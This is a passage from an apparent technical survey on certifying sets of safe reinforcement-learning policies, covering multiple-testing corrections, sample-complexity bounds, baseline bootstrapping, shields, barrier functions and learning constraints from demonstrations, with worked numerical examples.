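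In the robot example, the collision rate is 0.02 + 0.18p, where p is the probability of taking the fast route, and the limit is 5%. Suppose the owner tests p = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, with 10,000 trips for each of the 101 policies. If the sample averages match the true rates, the Bonferroni correction certifies policies up to p = 0.05, and fixed-sequence testing certifies them up to p = 0.09. The true safe set extends to p = 1/6.

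Policies with several adjustable settings often lack the obvious order that the robot's policies have. In *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) use half of the data to find an order. They look for the Pareto front, the combinations of settings that no other combination beats on every objective, and sort these from most to least clearly safe. They then run fixed-sequence testing on the other half of the data. Combinations off the front are never tested, and the guarantee holds for all the accepted combinations together.

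Pareto testing has been applied to BERT, a language model that classifies text, to decide which parts of its computation to skip. The aim was to choose from 6,480 combinations of settings so as to save as much computation as possible while limiting the loss of accuracy. Across five classification tasks, Pareto testing saved more computation than the other methods with a valid guarantee. Methods that did not correct for multiple tests exceeded the limit on accuracy loss more than the permitted 10% of the time.

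Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues also prove that a user may pick at random among the accepted settings for each new case. With policies, the user draws one certified policy at the start of each episode. The expected cost is then an average of costs within the limit, so it is within the limit too. If the robot's owner has certified p = 0 and p = 0.09, every value in between is also safe. Certifying a finite list of policies can therefore certify infinitely many, but only mixtures of those on the list.

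### Infinite families of policies

The weights of a neural network vary continuously, so they define infinitely many policies, and no finite number of trials would satisfy the Bonferroni correction. The alternative is to bound the estimation error for all policies at once. Let Ĵ_c(π) be the cost of π as estimated from the data. Uniform convergence means that, with enough data,

Pr( |Ĵ_c(π) − J_c(π)| ≤ ε for every π ) ≥ 1 − δ.

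This gives the certified set

Ĉ = {π : Ĵ_c(π) ≤ d − ε}.

If the error bound holds, every policy in the set has a true cost of at most (d − ε) + ε = d. Under the same bound, a policy with a true cost of d − 2ε or less has an estimated cost of at most d − ε, so it is in the set. The only safe policies the set can leave out are therefore those with a true cost within 2ε of the limit.

The set may therefore be empty if the safest policy's cost is within 2ε of the limit. The gap between that cost and the limit is called the slack. Since ε is usually proportional to one over the square root of the amount of data, halving the slack quadruples the data needed to guarantee a non-empty set.

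Finite data can cover infinitely many policies because they all act in the same environment. HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, study problems with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Their algorithm samples every action in every state n times and estimates the probability of each next state. The errors in these estimates do not depend on which policy is being evaluated. The paper shows that the resulting error in expected cost is at most √(SH³/n) for every policy at once, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

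An error of at most ε thus takes about SH³/ε² samples for each of the SA state-action pairs. With constants and logarithms, their theorem gives a total of

(256/ε²) · S²AH³ · ln(12(K + 2)SAH/δ),

where K is the number of cost limits. For a small problem with 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and one limit, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 540 billion samples. Such worst-case bounds are better guides to how the requirement grows than to how much data a real problem needs. Going from one limit to 100 adds only 27%. Doubling the horizon H multiplies the total by at least eight if ε stays the same. If ε grows in proportion to H, as the largest possible total cost does, the requirement roughly doubles.

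The theorem covers only one policy, which the algorithm chooses under the most favourable model that fits the data. This policy may exceed each limit by up to ε. The certified set Ĉ follows from the error bound used to prove the theorem. The method requires samples of every action in every state, including dangerous ones, so it suits a simulator better than a real machine.

When the data are logs from an existing policy, the amount needed depends on coverage. *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning in Time-Homogeneous, Reward-Free and Task-Agnostic Settings* (Yin and Wang, 2021) measures coverage by d_m, the smallest probability with which the logging policy visits any state-action pair it can reach. It proves that methods based on an estimated model need at least about H²S/(d_m ε²) episodes to evaluate all policies to within ε. About H²/(d_m ε²) episodes are enough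 for policies close to the best one in the estimated model, so evaluating all policies takes about S times as many.

*Learn then Test* also tries uniform bounds as an alternative to separate tests. They perform poorly in its experiments, as its authors expected, because they control the error at every setting, including settings nobody would choose.

In 2020, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues knew of no lower bounds for CMDPs. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári proved one in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022), for algorithms that can sample any state and action from a simulator. Here ε is the acceptable loss of reward, ζ is the slack and 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon. If the policy may slightly exceed the cost limit, about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples are enough, the same as without a limit. If it must respect the limit exactly, any algorithm needs about SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²)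 samples in the worst case. Under the exact limit, doubling the horizon multiplies the number of samples by 32 instead of 8, and halving the slack multiplies it by four. These results are for finding one good policy and don't cover certifying a set.

### One policy under many conditions

Multiple testing also arises when a single policy has to work under many conditions. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) considers a buyer who can run a vendor's policy but cannot inspect it. The buyer tests the policy in a simulator, adding different amounts of noise to its observations and actions. An episode fails if the policy does not complete the task or if its total cost exceeds a safety budget. A condition passes if an exact binomial upper bound on its failure probability is at most 5%. The bounds use a Bonferroni correction across conditions to give 90% overall confidence.

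They tested the method on three simulated robots from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of safe reinforcement learning tasks. The Ant robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit, while Point and Car have to reach goals and avoid hazards. For each robot they trained one policy with each of four algorithms: PPO, TRPO, and a version of each that penalises costs above a limit. Each policy ran for 10,000 episodes per condition. Only the TRPO policies with the penalty ever passed, under the following numbers of conditions:

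| Type of noise | Ant | Point | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Uniform | 2 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Bounded adversarial | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

No policy passed with Gaussian or uniform noise in its observations. The smaller amount of Gaussian noise raised the Ant policy's failure rate from 0.8% to 92%.

The Car policy was so close to the threshold that chance largely decided which conditions it passed. Without noise, it failed in 4.60% of episodes, and the upper bound on its failure rate, 5.10%, was just above the threshold. With a little Gaussian noise added to its actions, it failed in 4.44% of episodes and passed. In GS and colleagues' results, it passed 7 of the 12 delay conditions, including all those with the longest delay, though they call the policy unreliable when its actions are delayed.

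The certificate applies only to a fixed policy at the tested noise levels, not to levels in between or to another policy trained by the same algorithm. The correction also covers only the 9 to 15 conditions within each combination of policy and disturbance type. Each of the 52 combinations has its own 10% allowance for error, so a buyer who compares them all and picks the best result does not have 90% confidence in it. A single correction for all 516 tests would have raised the upper bounds only slightly. The bound for the Point policy without noise, for example, would rise from 3.3% to about 3.5%, still well below 5%.

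The results depend much more on the safety budget, which the buyer has to choose. The main results use a budget of 100 per episode, although the algorithms with a penalty were trained with a limit of 25. With a budget of 25, the average upper bound for the Ant policy under adversarial noise rises from 3% to 80%. Even without noise, the average cost of the Ant and Point policies was above 29, so neither would count as safe under an expected-cost limit of 25.

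GS and colleagues calculate that 45 episodes without a failure are enough to certify a single condition, while a policy with 100 failures needs 2,275 episodes. To save effort, they suggest adding episodes only while a pass still looks possible. But recalculating the bound counts as another test each time, so this plan needs its own correction.

### A region of network weights

SafeAdapt, which keeps a network's weights inside a safe box during retraining, certifies infinitely many policies without statistical tests. Anisimov and colleagues call the box a Rashomon set, a term that usually means a set of models that perform about equally well.

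SafeAdapt starts by labelling each action in each state according to whether it could lead to an unsafe state on the next step, rather than by running trials. A policy counts as safe if its most probable action is safe in every state where some action is unsafe. This condition is hard to optimise directly, so SafeAdapt uses a stricter one. In a state with M safe actions, the total probability that the policy gives to those actions must exceed M/(1 + M).

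With three safe actions and one unsafe action, for example, the total probability of the safe actions must exceed 3/4. At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/4, while the unsafe action has a probability below 1/4, so the most probable action is safe.

To check a box of weights, SafeAdapt gives each weight an interval and propagates the intervals through the network to get a lower bound on the total probability that any policy in the box assigns to safe actions. The algorithm then makes the box as large as it can while keeping the bound above the threshold. The guarantee has no failure probability because the bound is calculated rather than estimated from a sample.

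Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on Frozen Lake, a 4 × 4 grid where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. They trained a safe policy on one grid, then retrained it on a grid with the holes in other places, using SafeAdapt, unrestricted retraining, or elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for the first task. All three methods solved the new grid in all ten runs. On the original grid, the retrained policy still avoided the holes in all ten runs with SafeAdapt, six with elastic weight consolidation, and one with unrestricted retraining.

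In Poisoned Apple, where the agent must collect apples but avoid poisoned ones, SafeAdapt earned as much reward on the new task as unrestricted retraining. None of the methods led the agent to a poisoned apple on the original task, although the other two sometimes chose unsafe actions in states the agent did not visit. On larger versions of Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt remained safe on the original grid, but at 8 × 8 it lost a modest amount of reward on the new one.

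The certificate covers only the original task. A policy in the box may still fall into the new grid's holes, because the labels were not based on them. The certificate also holds only if the agent always takes its most probable action. In a state with only one safe action, the threshold is 1/2, so an agent that sampled its actions from the policy could take an unsafe action almost half the time.

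SafeAdapt also needs a safe policy to start from, a finite list of states and correct labels for all of them. The labels cover only the next step, so the method assumes every state has at least one safe action. This excludes cases like the car that is already too close to the wall to stop. The intervals also become looser as they pass through more layers, so for larger networks the box may be too small to contain a useful new policy.

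## Ruling out actions that a fixed dataset does not support

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed log of past decisions, such as a hospital's treatment records. It is useful when a team can't collect more data before deploying a new policy. The log usually contains very few examples of some actions. An algorithm that treats all its estimates as equally reliable will often pick a rare action that went well two or three times by luck. One remedy is to restrict the set of policies before training to those that don't favour actions with too little data.

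### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) introduced a simple restriction of this kind in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. Their method, SPIBB, takes the log and the baseline, which is the policy that produced the log. It has four steps:

1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the log, N(s, a).
2. Wherever the count is below a threshold N_min, fix the new policy's probability for that action at the baseline's.
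3. Build a model of the environment from the frequencies and average rewards in the log.
4. Among the policies that obey step 2, find the one with the highest return in this model.

The search therefore covers the set

Π_b = {π : π(a|s) = π_b(a|s) whenever N(s, a) < N_min},

where π_b is the baseline. Suppose that in one state the log has 500 tries of action A, 40 of action B and 3 of action C, and the threshold is 20. (An older policy produced part of this log, so the counts do not match the baseline's probabilities. The steps above still work, but the theorem below assumes that the baseline produced all the data.)

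| Action | Tries | Estimated value | Baseline | Unrestricted training | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 1.4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.95 |
| C | 3 | 5.0 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

Unrestricted training puts all the probability on C, whose high estimated value is based on three tries. SPIBB keeps C at 0.05 and gives the remaining 0.95 to B. With a threshold of 50, B would be fixed as well, so A would keep its 0.70 and the policy would match the baseline in this state.

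Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N_min) · ln(2SA·2^S/δ) ) − (estimated improvement).

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V_max is the largest possible size of the return, and the estimated improvement is how much the new policy outperforms the baseline in the model. Without the restriction, a similar guarantee would need a high count for every state-action pair. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) point out in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* that the lowest count is almost always zero, even on very small tasks. For a fixed V_max, the error grows linearly with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), while the data needed for importance weighting can grow exponentially with it.

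The bound is still very loose. With 20 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, a threshold of 20 gives an error term of about 118 times V_max, although the values of two policies can never differ by more than twice V_max. Reducing the error term to a tenth of V_max requires a threshold of about 28 million tries. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) aim to reduce such data requirements by exploiting structure in the environment's transition probabilities.

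Experimenters typically use thresholds of 3 to 10, so the practical case for SPIBB depends on experiments. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random datasets for each small test problem and trained a policy on each dataset. SPIBB had a higher average return than the existing methods, both over all runs and over the worst 1%.

### No worse than the baseline

"Safe" in this work means no worse than the baseline, up to ζ, and SPIBB compares rewards instead of costs. The guarantee therefore doesn't establish that a policy is safe if the baseline itself is unsafe. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) try to remove this dependence on the baseline in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They also mention an extension by Satija and colleagues that adds constraints on expected costs.

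Membership of Π_b is an even weaker property. The set includes the policy that puts the free 0.95 of probability on the worse of A and B, so it is not a certified set. The theorem covers the policy that SPIBB selects from Π_b.

Copying the baseline can also keep a dangerous action in the policy. If all three tries of C ended badly, SPIBB would still take C 5% of the time. Laroche and colleagues also tested a looser variant, which may lower the probability of a rarely tried action but not raise it. This variant would never take C. It loses the theoretical guarantee, but it was even safer than the original in their experiments.

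In medicine or customer service, the log often records what people did but not the probabilities behind their choices. Simão and colleagues estimate the baseline from the log as the fraction of visits to a state in which each action was taken, and treat all actions as equally likely in states the log never visits. They prove that this adds at most

(2R_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (3SA + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2n) )

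to ζ, where n is the number of trajectories, R_max is the largest reward and 2δ′ is the extra failure probability. For 20 states, 4 actions, δ′ = 0.05 and 10,000 trajectories, the addition is about 22% of the largest possible return. In their experiments, the estimated baseline cost little performance compared with the true one.

An estimated baseline describes the combined behavior of the policies that produced the log. For the state in the example, its action probabilities would be 0.92, 0.07 and 0.006, a blend of the older policy and the current one. If only the current policy is known to be safe, the blend is not guaranteed to be safe.

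### Restricting the set or penalising uncertainty

Other offline methods leave every policy available but lower the estimated value of actions with little data. One, RaMDP, reduces the reward by a penalty inversely proportional to the square root of the count. Another, DUIPI, estimates the standard deviation of each action's value and subtracts a multiple of it. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) compared methods that lower values with methods that restrict the set of policies, using 10,000 runs on each of two benchmarks. The first, Random MDPs, consists of randomly generated environments with 50 states. In the second, Wet Chicken, a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall, but has to start again if it goes over.

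On Random MDPs, RaMDP and DUIPI had the best average returns once the log held at least 20 trajectories. In the worst 1% of runs, however, RaMDP did very badly with small logs, and so did DUIPI with fewer than 100 trajectories. SPIBB and its relatives did well on this measure even with small logs, because they stay close to the baseline when data are scarce, but DUIPI overtook them on larger logs. On Wet Chicken, RaMDP again had the best average, and the methods that restrict the policy set had the best worst-case results. Scholl and colleagues conclude that restricting the set produces good policies more consistently, while penalties tend to give a better average. They tuned each method to the benchmark, which would be hard for a team with only a log.

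Scholl and colleagues also found an error in the safety proof for a softer restriction. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) lets a policy depart from the baseline on any action, but by less where the data are scarce. Its safety proof assumes that uncertainty does not grow too fast from one step to the next. Scholl and colleagues give a simple counterexample in which a state's only action leads to one of n end states with equal probability. The first state's visits are divided among the end states, so the average uncertainty of the end states is at least √n times as large. The proof allows a factor below 1/γ, which is about 1.05 for γ = 0.95, so even two end states violate the assumption. They repaired the method by also requiring the new policy to look at least as good as the baseline in every state, and the repaired version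 performed almost as well as the original.

### A shield computed from the dataset

Galesloot and colleagues replace the assumption of a safe baseline with an explicit requirement that the agent reach a target state without first entering an unsafe one. The engineer labels the unsafe and target states and sets a limit θ on the probability of failure. The engineer must also know which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are.

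The method first puts an interval around each transition probability. Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin on either side of the estimate,

η = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2N(s, a)) ),

where K is the number of possible transitions. Dividing δ by K, as in a Bonferroni correction, makes all the intervals hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The result is an interval MDP, a collection of all the environments whose transition probabilities fit inside the intervals.

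The next step computes the worst case. A target state has value 1 and an unsafe state has value 0. For every other state,

Q(s, a) = min_P Σ P(s′) V(s′) and V(s) = max_a Q(s, a),

where P ranges over the distributions of the next state s′ that fit the intervals. Q(s, a) is then the probability of success after action a if the agent continues as safely as possible and every unknown probability is as unfavourable as the data allow. The shield permits the action if Q(s, a) > 1 − θ.

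Suppose actions A, B and C each lead either to the target or into a hole. A ended in a hole in 25 of 500 tries and B in 2 of 40, so the estimated risk is 5% for both. With δ = 0.1 and 768 possible transitions, the margin is 0.098 for A and 0.347 for B. Adding the margin to the estimate gives worst-case risks of about 15% and 40%, so a shield with a 20% limit permits A and blocks B. C was tried only three times, and its margin is greater than 1. The data therefore put no bound on its risk, and the shield blocks it too.

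*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) recomputes a similar shield as new data arrive and contrasts this worst-case reading with an optimistic one. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust (worst-case) shield blocks the action and an optimistic shield permits it. An optimistic shield helps an agent explore, but that is no use to someone who cannot collect more data.

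Finally, Galesloot and colleagues combine SPIBB with the shield. They remove the blocked actions from the baseline and divide their probability equally among the permitted ones. SPIBB then improves on this shielded baseline without choosing a blocked action. In the example, ordinary SPIBB would move 0.95 of the probability to B, while the shielded version always takes A.

### What the theorem guarantees

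The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every permitted action also meets the limit in the real environment. If all the intervals are correct, the set of environments over which the method took the minimum includes the real one, so the true probability of success is at least as high as the computed one.

But this probability assumes that the agent behaves as safely as it can after the action. Suppose an agent passes ten hazards. At each one it can take a shortcut with a 10% risk of falling or go round with no risk. After any shortcut it could still go round all the remaining hazards, so a limit of 20% permits every shortcut. A policy that takes all ten shortcuts falls 65% of the time. Galesloot and colleagues call any policy that uses only permitted actions "θ-safe", but the total risk of such a policy over a trajectory can exceed θ. They deliberately ignore past risk to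 keep the computation tractable. The set of permitted policies is therefore not a certified set for a limit of θ on total risk.

The theorem also assumes that every state has at least one action that meets the limit. When a state has none, the implementation permits the safest action and any others whose worst-case probabilities are close to that action's. The agent can still act, but the limit is no longer guaranteed to hold.

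This fallback probably matters in the largest experiment, Pacman, where θ is 1%. An action that might lead straight to a ghost passes only if its interval margin is below 0.01. Getting the margin that small takes nearly 15,000 tries of the action in a single state, even without the correction for multiple transitions, and the game has about 118,000 states.

### Results on four benchmarks

| Benchmark | Task | States | Risk limit θ |
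|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | Reach a goal and avoid five traps | 50 | 20% |
| Wet Chicken | Get close to a waterfall without going over | 26 | 20% |
| Frozen Lake | Cross slippery ice with holes on an 8 × 8 grid | 64 | 20% |
| Pacman | Cross a 7 × 7 maze with two ghosts | about 118,000 | 1% |

Galesloot and colleagues set δ = 0.1 and compared SPIBB and DUIPI with and without the shield. They varied the dataset size on a logarithmic scale, measuring it in trajectories for three benchmarks and in single transitions for Wet Chicken, which has no natural end. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times and reported the average return and the average of the worst ten runs.

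With small datasets, the shielded methods consistently had higher average returns than the unshielded ones, and the gain was generally larger in the worst runs. In Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every dataset size. With large datasets, shielded and unshielded methods usually performed about equally well, so the shield did not prevent the methods from learning near-optimal policies on these tasks.

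Only unsafe states gave negative rewards, so a policy with a negative return sometimes reaches an unsafe state. The shielded methods kept their average return above zero in three benchmarks and started slightly below zero in Random MDPs, where many actions carry some risk of eventually reaching a trap. In Frozen Lake, they almost never produced a policy with a negative return. With little data, though, their policies avoided the holes but did not reach the goal, so they did not meet the formal requirement, which includes reaching the target.

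These results are evidence that the shield improves training on small datasets. They are weaker evidence that it enforces the safety limit, because a policy can have a positive average return and still fail more often than θ allows. The shielded methods were also given extra information in the comparison, the labels and the map of possible transitions. In three of the four benchmarks, the baseline acted at random half the time, which left many bad actions for a shield to remove.

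More data sometimes made the shielded baseline worse. As the intervals narrow, the worst-case risks fall and more actions pass the same limit. With small datasets, the wide intervals blocked actions that were within the limit but still risky. Galesloot and colleagues chose a value of θ that worked well for small datasets and used it for all sizes.

### Safe policies that a list of actions cannot express

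A shield lists the permitted actions for each state separately, so a policy's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another. A shield therefore cannot express a risk budget shared by several states.

Suppose a delivery robot passes two shortcuts, each with a 4% risk of a collision, and the limit for the whole trip is 5%. Taking either shortcut alone is safe, but taking both brings the risk to nearly 8%. A list of permitted actions can't express the rule "at most one shortcut". If it permits both shortcuts, it allows an unsafe policy, and if it forbids one, it excludes the safe policies that use it.

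Adding the risk taken so far to the state solves this problem. The robot may then take the second shortcut only if it skipped the first. The log does not have to grow, because the collision risks do not depend on the running total, but the computation has to cover many more states. A list of permitted actions still cannot limit how often a policy takes each one. SPIBB's set can fix an action's probability between 0 and 1, but that probability comes from the baseline instead of the cost limit.

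### Invariant sets for continuous states

The interval method estimates each state-action pair separately. This does not work for continuous quantities such as position and speed, because a log rarely contains exactly the same state twice. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case by computing a set of states from which some policy can keep the system inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε.

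In a linear MDP, the probability of landing in any given region is a weighted sum of features of the current state and action. The engineer supplies the features and the algorithm estimates the weights, so tries in one state also inform the estimates for others. For each state x and action u, the algorithm computes a cautious estimate of the probability of staying inside the set:

w·φ(x, u) − β · √( φ(x, u)ᵀ V⁻¹ φ(x, u) ).

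φ is the vector of features, w is the vector of estimated weights, and V summarises the features of all the logged tries. The square root is large when the log has few similar tries, and β sets the confidence level.

The algorithm starts with the states the engineer labelled safe and removes those from which no policy has a high enough cautious estimate. Each removal makes it harder to stay inside the set, so the algorithm repeats the calculation until it removes no more states. For continuous states, it also needs a grid and an extra margin to account for the gaps between grid points.

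The main theorem applies to a set fixed before anyone looks at the data, but this search uses the data to choose its final set. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore collect a second, independent dataset to evaluate the final set once, for the same reason that a Seldonian algorithm holds back safety data. They also warn that, for horizons longer than one step, a policy may lose the N-step guarantee if it chooses freely among the permitted actions at each step.

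The method was designed for use during learning, so it needs a seed set as well as the features. The seed set is a small region, together with actions that keep the system inside it with probability at least 1 − ε at each step. The engineer has to provide this set, and the data can then enlarge the region.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the shield on a version of MountainCar in which the car can leave the permitted range of positions and speeds. They used 108 features and a grid of 200 positions by 30 speeds. For each of two learning algorithms, they ran 30 training runs with the shield and 30 without:

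| Learning algorithm | Runs with no unsafe step, without → with shield | Runs that reached the goal, without → with shield |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9 → 30 | 23 → 28 |
| SARSA | 9 → 30 | 23 → 20 |

The drop for SARSA is plausible because the car has to build up speed to reach the goal, and the shield restricts actions near the edge of the safe region. All 30 runs were safe, but at 95% confidence the true rate of unsafe runs could still be as high as 9.5%. The researchers also tuned the confidence margin by hand instead of deriving it from the theorem, so the experiment shows the shield is useful but does not test the certificate.

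### Barrier functions and larger systems

A barrier function B(x) assigns each state a number that is zero or more inside a safe region and negative outside it. A controller keeps the system inside the region by choosing actions that stop B from falling too quickly as it approaches zero. Any controller that meets this condition is safe if the barrier is valid and the model of the system's motion is accurate.

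Choi, Strong and colleagues (2025) compute a related function in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data*. Each data point records a state, a control input and how fast the state was changing. The engineer supplies a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the effect of the same input can differ between nearby states. For a state not in the data, the method considers the worst effect each recorded input could have there and picks the input whose worst effect is best. They prove that the resulting safe set is certain to lie inside the true one if the constant is correct and the measurements are exact.

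The method was tested on a simulated tiltrotor aircraft with three state variables: airspeed, flight path angle and rotor tilt. Starting from a small region with a known backup controller, it recovered 51.6% of the true safe set's volume after 20 rounds of data collection, and no flight became unsafe. Each round took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor. The method evaluates a grid over all the state variables, and the grid grows exponentially with their number. Even in this test, the constants were estimated from flight data, so the proof depends on those estimates.

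A neural network can represent a barrier without a grid. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) train one from a fixed dataset in *V-OCBF*. Their method starts from the rule

B(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max_u B(x′) },

where ℓ(x) is negative in states that count as failures and x′ is the state that follows action u. A state is thus only as safe as the worst point on the best path from it. The maximum would include actions missing from the data, so training instead uses only recorded transitions and gives more weight to those with safer outcomes. A separately learned model of the system's motion then helps the controller find the acceptable action closest to the one that an ordinary policy proposes.

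In a simulation where a vehicle had to avoid an obstacle, a policy that imitated the dataset was safe in 48.9% of episodes. Adding V-OCBF raised this to 98.3%. Three earlier neural barrier methods reached 92.5% to 93.6%, and FISOR, an offline method without a separate safety filter, reached 95.8%. V-OCBF reached 99.5% when it used the vehicle's true equations of motion instead of the learned model. Five other simulated robots, including the four-legged Ant, have too many state variables for a grid, and V-OCBF had the lowest violation rates on those too.

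Tayal and colleagues state that the learned barrier "is not a formally verified certificate", because errors in the network or the motion model can break the guarantee. A team could still certify the finished controller by testing it on new episodes, as it could any other single policy.

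## Building the set from demonstrations of safe behaviour

The methods described so far need someone to say what counts as harm, by supplying a cost function, labelling unsafe states or judging responses. Often nobody can write this down completely. A good driver keeps a sensible distance from other cars without being able to state the rule. Recordings of such drivers still contain information about the limits they keep to. Lindner and colleagues use this information to compute a set of safe policies, with a method called Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL).

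### Averages of safe behaviour

CoCoRL starts from k demonstrated policies π₁, …, π_k. The demonstrators may have different goals, such as turning left, turning right or arriving quickly, but they all stay within the same unknown cost limits. The engineer supplies a list of m features, such as whether the car is over the speed limit. Each cost must be a weighted sum of these features, but the engineer doesn't need to know the weights. A policy's feature expectations are the expected discounted totals f(π) introduced earlier.

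If cost j has weights w_j and limit d_j, its expected value is w_j · f(π). Now suppose that a new policy's feature expectations are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones, f(π) = Σ λ_i f(π_i), where the λ_i are non-negative and add up to 1. Then

w_j · f(π) = Σ λ_i (w_j · f(π_i)) ≤ Σ λ_i d_j = d_j.

This holds for every cost, so the new policy is safe. The true safe set is convex for the same reason. The region of all such averages is the convex hull of the demonstrations. In two dimensions, it is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. CoCoRL returns every policy whose feature expectations lie in the hull. This set includes more than random mixtures of the demonstrators, because a policy can have the same average features as a mixture but behave quite differently.

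For example, suppose the two features are the minutes per trip that a car spends speeding and the minutes it spends too close to the car ahead. The true limit on each is 4, but the algorithm does not know this. Three demonstrators have feature expectations of (1,1), (4,1) and (1,4), so the hull is a triangle.

| Policy | Truly safe | In the set from three demonstrations | In the set after a fourth at (4,4) |
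|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (3,3) | Yes | No | Yes |
| (0,0) | Yes | No | No |
| (5,2) | No | No | No |

The policy at (2,2) is an equal average of the three demonstrations. A policy at (3,3) would need weights of 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3, but the proof holds only for nonnegative weights. Adding a demonstration at (4,4) makes the convex hull a square that contains (3,3).

The set also excludes (0,0), which represents a driver who never speeds or tailgates, because the algorithm isn't given the information that less speeding is better. An engineer who knows that increasing a feature never lowers a cost could also admit any policy whose features are all at or below those of some point in the hull. This would add (0,0) but still exclude (3,3).

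The sides of the triangle are the lines x = 1, y = 1 and x + y = 5. CoCoRL turns them into three cost limits and passes these to an ordinary CMDP algorithm, which can maximise any new reward. The algorithm must find the feature expectations of each policy it considers. In their driving tests, Lindner and colleagues did this by running candidate policies in the simulator, including some outside the set. The guarantee therefore covers the policy the search returns but not the ones it tries on the way.

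### What the demonstrations leave undecided

No method could justify adding (3,3) to the set from these three demonstrations alone, because they also fit a single limit of 5 on the sum of the two features, and (3,3) has a sum of 6. As noted earlier, every policy outside the hull is unsafe under some costs that fit all the demonstrations. Lindner and colleagues show that this holds even if each demonstrator was optimal for some unknown reward. The hull is therefore the largest set that the demonstrations justify without a further assumption, such as the one about the direction of harm.

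If we assume that the demonstrators are optimal, we can also identify some unsafe policies. Suppose each demonstrator maximised a reward that is a weighted sum of the features, and that this reward did not give all the demonstrations the same value. A policy at (5.5, 0.5) lies beyond (4,1), seen from the other two demonstrations. Any reward that makes (4,1) the best of the three gives (5.5, 0.5) a higher value, so the policy must be unsafe, or the demonstrator would have chosen it. We still can't tell whether policies at (3,3) and (5,5) are safe.

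Lindner and colleagues suggest using the undecided region to choose which demonstrations to ask for next. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) applies this idea to robot motion. Its algorithm picks start and goal positions for which an expert's next demonstration should reduce uncertainty about the constraint. It needs no examples of violations.

### How much data the set needs

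The safety proof asks nothing of the demonstrators' skill. A timid driver is as valid a demonstrator as a skilled one but may add little to the set. To guarantee that the set will eventually contain the best safe policy, Lindner and colleagues assume that every demonstrator is exactly optimal, that all rewards are weighted sums of the features, and that future tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. For each such reward, some corner of the true safe set is optimal, so the set only has to collect the corners. If there are N of them, then after

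k ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − δ/N)

demonstrations, the set contains a best safe policy for a new task with probability at least 1 − δ. For the square in the example, with four corners and δ = 0.05, this comes to 349 demonstrations.

In the worst case, the number of corners grows on the order of n^⌊m/2⌋, where n is the number of limits and m is the number of features. With 20 limits, going from four features to ten raises the number of corners from 400 to 3.2 million and the worst-case number of demonstrations required from about 72,000 to over a billion. In small test problems with a single state, CoCoRL needed more demonstrations when there were more features, but the number of limits made no noticeable difference.

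Another theorem covers imperfect demonstrators, who choose a safe policy with probability proportional to exp(β × return). It is almost no help in deciding how much data to collect, because with four features, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, it requires more than 10¹⁸ demonstrations. The proof also treats a probability density as the probability of landing exactly on a corner. That probability is zero when policies vary continuously, so the set can approach the corners but should not be expected to reach them after any finite number of demonstrations.

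All of this takes the demonstrators' feature expectations as known, whereas in practice they are averages over recorded trajectories. Lindner and colleagues prove that with enough recordings, every policy in the estimated hull stays within ε of every limit, with probability at least 1 − δ. They put the number of trajectories per demonstrator at m ln(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)). Their proof leaves out a square, however, and this number can be too small. Since each trajectory's total cost lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), Hoeffding's inequality gives

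ln(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²).

For 200 demonstrators, four features, four limits, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the corrected number is about 48,000 trajectories from each demonstrator, compared with about 19,000 in the published version.

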